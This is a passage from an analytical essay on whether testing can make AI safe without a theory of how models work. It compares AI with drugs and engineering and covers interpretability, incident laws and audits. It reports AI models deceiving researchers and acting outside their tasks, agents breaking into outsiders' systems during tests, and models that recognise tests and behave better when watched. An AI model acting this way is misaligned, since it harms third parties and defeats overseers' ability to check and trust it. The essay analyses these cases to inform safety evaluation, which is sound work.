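Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on this dispute and found no consensus and no trend towards one. One objection they quote concerns safety. The benefit measured in a drug trial usually carries over to other hospitals, but a model's accuracy may not. A model that had outperformed eye specialists at detecting diabetic eye disease could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Blackman and Veerapen answer that such failures come from the training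 data and the testing, and that attaching an explanation to each result would not prevent them. They seem right about the Thai hospital, where a trial under local conditions was enough to find the problem.

Another difference is that a drug's mechanism stays constant. *Lost in digitalization* (Stier, 2026) distinguishes "locked" systems, which stop changing after training, from "adaptive" ones, which keep adjusting their calculations after approval. The version of an adaptive system tested in a trial may no longer exist a year later. Stier adds that even a locked system can become unpredictable if it draws on new databases. Hospitals can avoid most of this problem by using locked systems with fixed data sources, but they would give up some of the improvement expected from adaptive systems.

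A case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 shows why London's restriction to tested tasks matters. A neural network trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. They did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used these scores to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. Heart doctors made a similar mistake before the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial.

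### Whether this kind of ignorance is new

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, rejects the comparison with older technologies. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he calls the lack of understanding of AI "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology." Taken literally, that is wrong, because doctors have used general anaesthesia since 1846 without an agreed account of how it works. A footnote in the essay lists other things people understand in principle but not in detail, though most, such as snowflakes and economies, are not technologies.

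Amodei's argument about deceit is stronger. Developers look for deceit by observing a model's behavior, but a deceptive model would behave well when observed. Amodei compares this to asking people whether they are terrorists. Their answers may provide some information, but nobody would rely on them.

Anthropic therefore wants to inspect the inside of a model, much as a doctor uses a brain scan. Its researchers found more than 30 million "features", patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, in one medium-sized model, and Amodei thought that even a small model may contain a billion. In one exercise, a team hid a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some using tools for inspecting the model's insides. Amodei would "bet strongly" that such scans will diagnose problems reliably within five to ten years, and Anthropic aims to detect most problems by 2027. The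 company has an interest in this view because it hopes to profit from models it can explain, though it has continued to sell models it can't yet explain.

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, compares testing in aeronautics, medicine and AI more carefully. Aeronautical engineers test an aircraft against a theory that already predicts roughly how it should behave. In medicine, testing makes treatments reliable although doctors understand them only in part. In AI, according to Nguyen, testing "substitutes for" understanding. The line between medicine and AI is less sharp than this suggests, because psychiatrists also found the dosing rule for electroconvulsive therapy by testing alone.

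A clearer difference, according to Nguyen, is that AI developers train their systems to do well on the same measures they use to judge them, whereas chemists don't keep adjusting lithium to improve its score. Once a score becomes a target, a system can raise it without gaining the ability it was meant to measure. For instance, chat models trained on people's ratings learned to agree with users at the expense of the truth. Networks also learn accidental patterns, such as an association between cows and grass that makes them much better at recognising cows on grass than on a beach.

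Nguyen thinks testing may be enough to make AI more capable, but not to keep powerful agents from doing catastrophic harm. For that, researchers would have to understand whether a model's objectives stay the same in situations unlike its training.

### Applying the eight conditions

The second premise can be checked against the eight conditions that helped keep the older practices safe. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or forecast the weather, do one task with one kind of input. General agents do open-ended tasks and act through software. The ratings for these systems are as rough as those for the six older practices.

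| Condition | Narrow systems | General agents |
|---|---|---|
| The thing used stays the same | Yes, if locked | No |
| Exposure can be measured | Yes | Partly |
| A rule holds within a known range | Partly | No |
| Failure shows quickly | Partly | Partly |
| Each failure is limited and separate | Partly | No |
| Use can be stopped or reversed | Partly | Partly |
| Understood science covers the main danger | Yes | Partly |
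| Someone records harm and can change practice | Yes | Partly |

General models change too quickly to build up a track record. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, added GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month and planned another model for October. The harm from medicines that were later withdrawn often took years to discover. New versions of a model share a lot with old ones, so the earlier record is some evidence of how they will behave, but nobody can derive which behaviors will remain after the next round of training.

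Measuring exposure is fairly easy. A hospital can count the scans a system reads, and a company can log everything its agents do. OpenAI monitors full records of its agents' work, including their written reasoning. But anyone can run a model whose weights are public without keeping a log, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

The range in which a model can be trusted is harder to define. A hospital can at least require the scanner, the lighting and the kind of patient to match those in the trial. Nguyen notes that researchers have no generally reliable way to tell when an open-ended request lies outside the training data. Someone who gives an agent a new task may leave the tested range without any sign of it, whereas an engineer who uses the W-3 correlation for nuclear fuel knows the pressures at which its range ends.

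Forecasters can compare Thursday's forecast with Thursday's weather. A tumour that an image reader misses may not show up for a year, although a radiologist can recheck a sample of the scans straight away. Agents' failures can also stay hidden. Several times in 2026, companies and a government institute found that agents in security tests had attacked or broken into outsiders' systems. OpenAI learned of one break-in a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes another in January that the company found only in August. Developers probably watch such tests more closely than customers watch ordinary use.

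Every copy of a model has the same faults, much as every C-141 had the same wing design. An image reader that misses one kind of tumour will miss it in all 100 hospitals that use it. Each missed tumour harms only one patient, and the hospitals can reread the scans. But copies of an agent can act on the same computer system at the same time, so their failures can combine.

A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall an open-weight model people have downloaded or undo a payment an agent has made. Stopping also depends on the company's judgement. OpenAI stopped training new models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 to strengthen its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August that it was pausing some work, just after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough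 for it to carry on.

Established science covers the main danger of narrow systems fairly well. Doctors know what an untreated tumour does, and meteorologists can check an AI forecast against one calculated from the physics of the atmosphere. Engineers can limit agents with ordinary computer security, such as cutting them off from the internet or denying them access to money. These limits work whatever goes on inside the neural network, just as a doctor can control lithium through the kidneys without knowing how it affects mood. But people have to set them up correctly. In the cases that Anthropic reviewed, a configuration error left test systems connected to the internet after someone had told the model they were offline. The limits also do little to prevent harm from the permitted work itself, such as a hidden flaw in code that a customer asked for.

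In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices, including AI systems that read scans, must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA. Records for general models are patchier. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor that classifies incidents from news articles, so it misses any harm that no journalist reports. One entry, *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), has a summary written by AI.

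### What tests before release can catch

OpenAI shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its own tests. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Gangwar, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, so the company probably gave up a lot by shelving it.

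This resembles a drug failing in its last trial. It is good evidence that the tests can find serious faults and that a company will sometimes act on them, but it does not show how many faults the tests miss. Companies could estimate that by planting known faults in models, as Anthropic did in its exercise, and counting how many the testers find, but planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

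A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from rerunning one of its security tests with several models. Newer Claude models attacked less often than the earlier Claude Mythos 5, but they also stated more often that they were in a test (AISI, 2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If training explains it, the newer models should also behave better in ordinary use, but they may not if the cause is awareness.

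A drug can't recognise a trial, but a machine can be built to recognise a test. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and to clean their exhaust fully only during them. Researchers uncovered the difference in 2014 by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. AI companies can similarly study records of real use. Volkswagen's engineers, however, had written the deception into the software and could have explained it, whereas nobody designs an AI model to recognise tests.

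Tools for examining a model's internals help to some extent. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes its main figures from Anthropic's own audit. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for barely estimating how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Researchers can turn features inside a network up or down, so they could weaken those linked to test awareness and rerun the same tests.

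The effect on a clean test record could be small or very large. Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 10,000 test runs but recognises the test in 43 percent of them, so those runs give no information about its behaviour in ordinary use. With only the remaining 5,700 runs, the upper limit on the rate of harm rises from about 3 in 10,000 to about 5 in 10,000. But the model may have recognised exactly the runs that offered a real opportunity to do harm, and the others would then provide almost no evidence of how it behaves when it has one.

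A model's stated reasons are not a reliable guide either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned, with poor justification, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for models from other companies and recommends that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

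None of the six older practices involves anything that pursues a goal. A worn brake pad fails because of heat and pressure, regardless of the mechanic's precautions elsewhere. An agent trained to complete tasks may try one route after another when something blocks it, so its failures will tend to occur where the safeguards are weakest. The 3/n rule is a poor guide here because it assumes independent trials, and repeated attempts to get past an obstacle are not independent. Security engineers plan for human attackers who behave this way by looking for the weakest point instead of calculating an average.

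### Proposed substitutes for a theory

Scherer (2017), in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, accepts that society can live with poorly understood drugs because they go through long testing before sale. Scherer concludes that AI also needs rigorous testing, but doubts that a similar system to the FDA's would work for such a complex digital technology. Companies and lawmakers have since adopted or proposed several measures that resemble parts of the FDA's system.

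AI companies can release a model in stages, much as drug companies test a drug in stages. OpenAI limited the first release of Astra because of concerns about hacking, according to Fortune. Drug companies decide beforehand which outcomes to count, and in the later stages they usually compare the drug with a placebo or another treatment. A limited release of a model is a trial in this sense only if the company has decided which harms to count and how many of them would stop the release. The first users may also differ from later ones, as they did with benoxaprofen.

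Incident reporting is now partly a legal duty. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Critical incidents under the California law include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury.

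Doctors can report any suspected side effect of a drug, and most withdrawals of medicines have been based on such reports. A system that collects only critical incidents may miss a slow build-up of smaller ones. The new laws are better suited to the rare disasters that lawmakers fear most, but a report filed after a disaster can only help prevent the next one.

Neither state's law requires an independent audit. The FDA, by comparison, examines the data from a company's drug trials and can reach its own conclusions. Anthropic's search for security incidents suggests that outside checks of AI companies would be worthwhile. The company used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others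 as serious. Zittrain's proposal to open important algorithms to academics would allow more checks of this kind. But auditors have no theory from which to calculate how a general model should behave, as they can calculate the load a bridge should carry, so an audit can establish whether the company did its tests properly but not whether those tests were enough.

Restricting a model's uses works well when the task is narrow. A hospital can approve a locked system for chest scans from certain machines, much as a drug label names a disease and a dose. A general model has no comparable list of uses. Its developer can train it to refuse some requests, and OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so it can refuse more requests from users the company flags as high-risk. Limits on an agent's access to networks, files and money are more dependable, because engineers can check them without understanding the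 model.

### Whether the substitutes are enough

One argument that these measures suffice is that AI developers have advantages doctors never had. They can keep a full record of what a model did, restore the same model and replay a failure under slightly different conditions, as AISI did. Doctors could not repeat Hannah Greener's operation with less chloroform. A developer that finds a fault can also correct every copy it hosts.

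Evidence that a deep learning system is reliable can accumulate quickly. A service that handles ten million tasks a day completes three million in about seven hours. If the tasks were independent and someone would have noticed any serious failure, three million tasks without one would put the failure rate below one in a million. Anaesthesia became far safer while researchers still disagreed about its mechanism. Waiting for a theory would have left patients in pain for more than a century, and keeping accurate AI out of hospitals would lead to avoidable deaths.

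The case against is that early failures of the older practices did limited damage, so people could learn from them. If a capable agent's first serious failure could damage a power grid or a banking system, its developers would have to show beforehand that such a failure was extremely unlikely. Butler and Finelli found that testing could not show this for flight software, which does a fixed job and doesn't detect when it is being tested. For general agents, much of the evidence also goes out of date with each new model. The ten million daily tasks are weaker evidence than they seem, because copies of one model are not independent and people may overlook the failures that matter most. A wide safety margin would help, but nobody knows how to measure how close an agent's normal behaviour is to a disastrous failure.

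The case for the substitutes is convincing for locked, narrow systems. These systems meet enough of the conditions for the comparison with lithium or pipe flow to hold, as long as hospitals and forecasters test them where they will use them and keep checking the results. The case is much weaker for general agents, to a degree that depends on what people allow them to do. An agent that drafts code in an isolated system is close to Chan's co-pilot, provided that a programmer who can judge the code checks it. An agent with free access to the internet and a company's bank account fails several of the conditions, and none of the proposed substitutes yet makes up for those failures.
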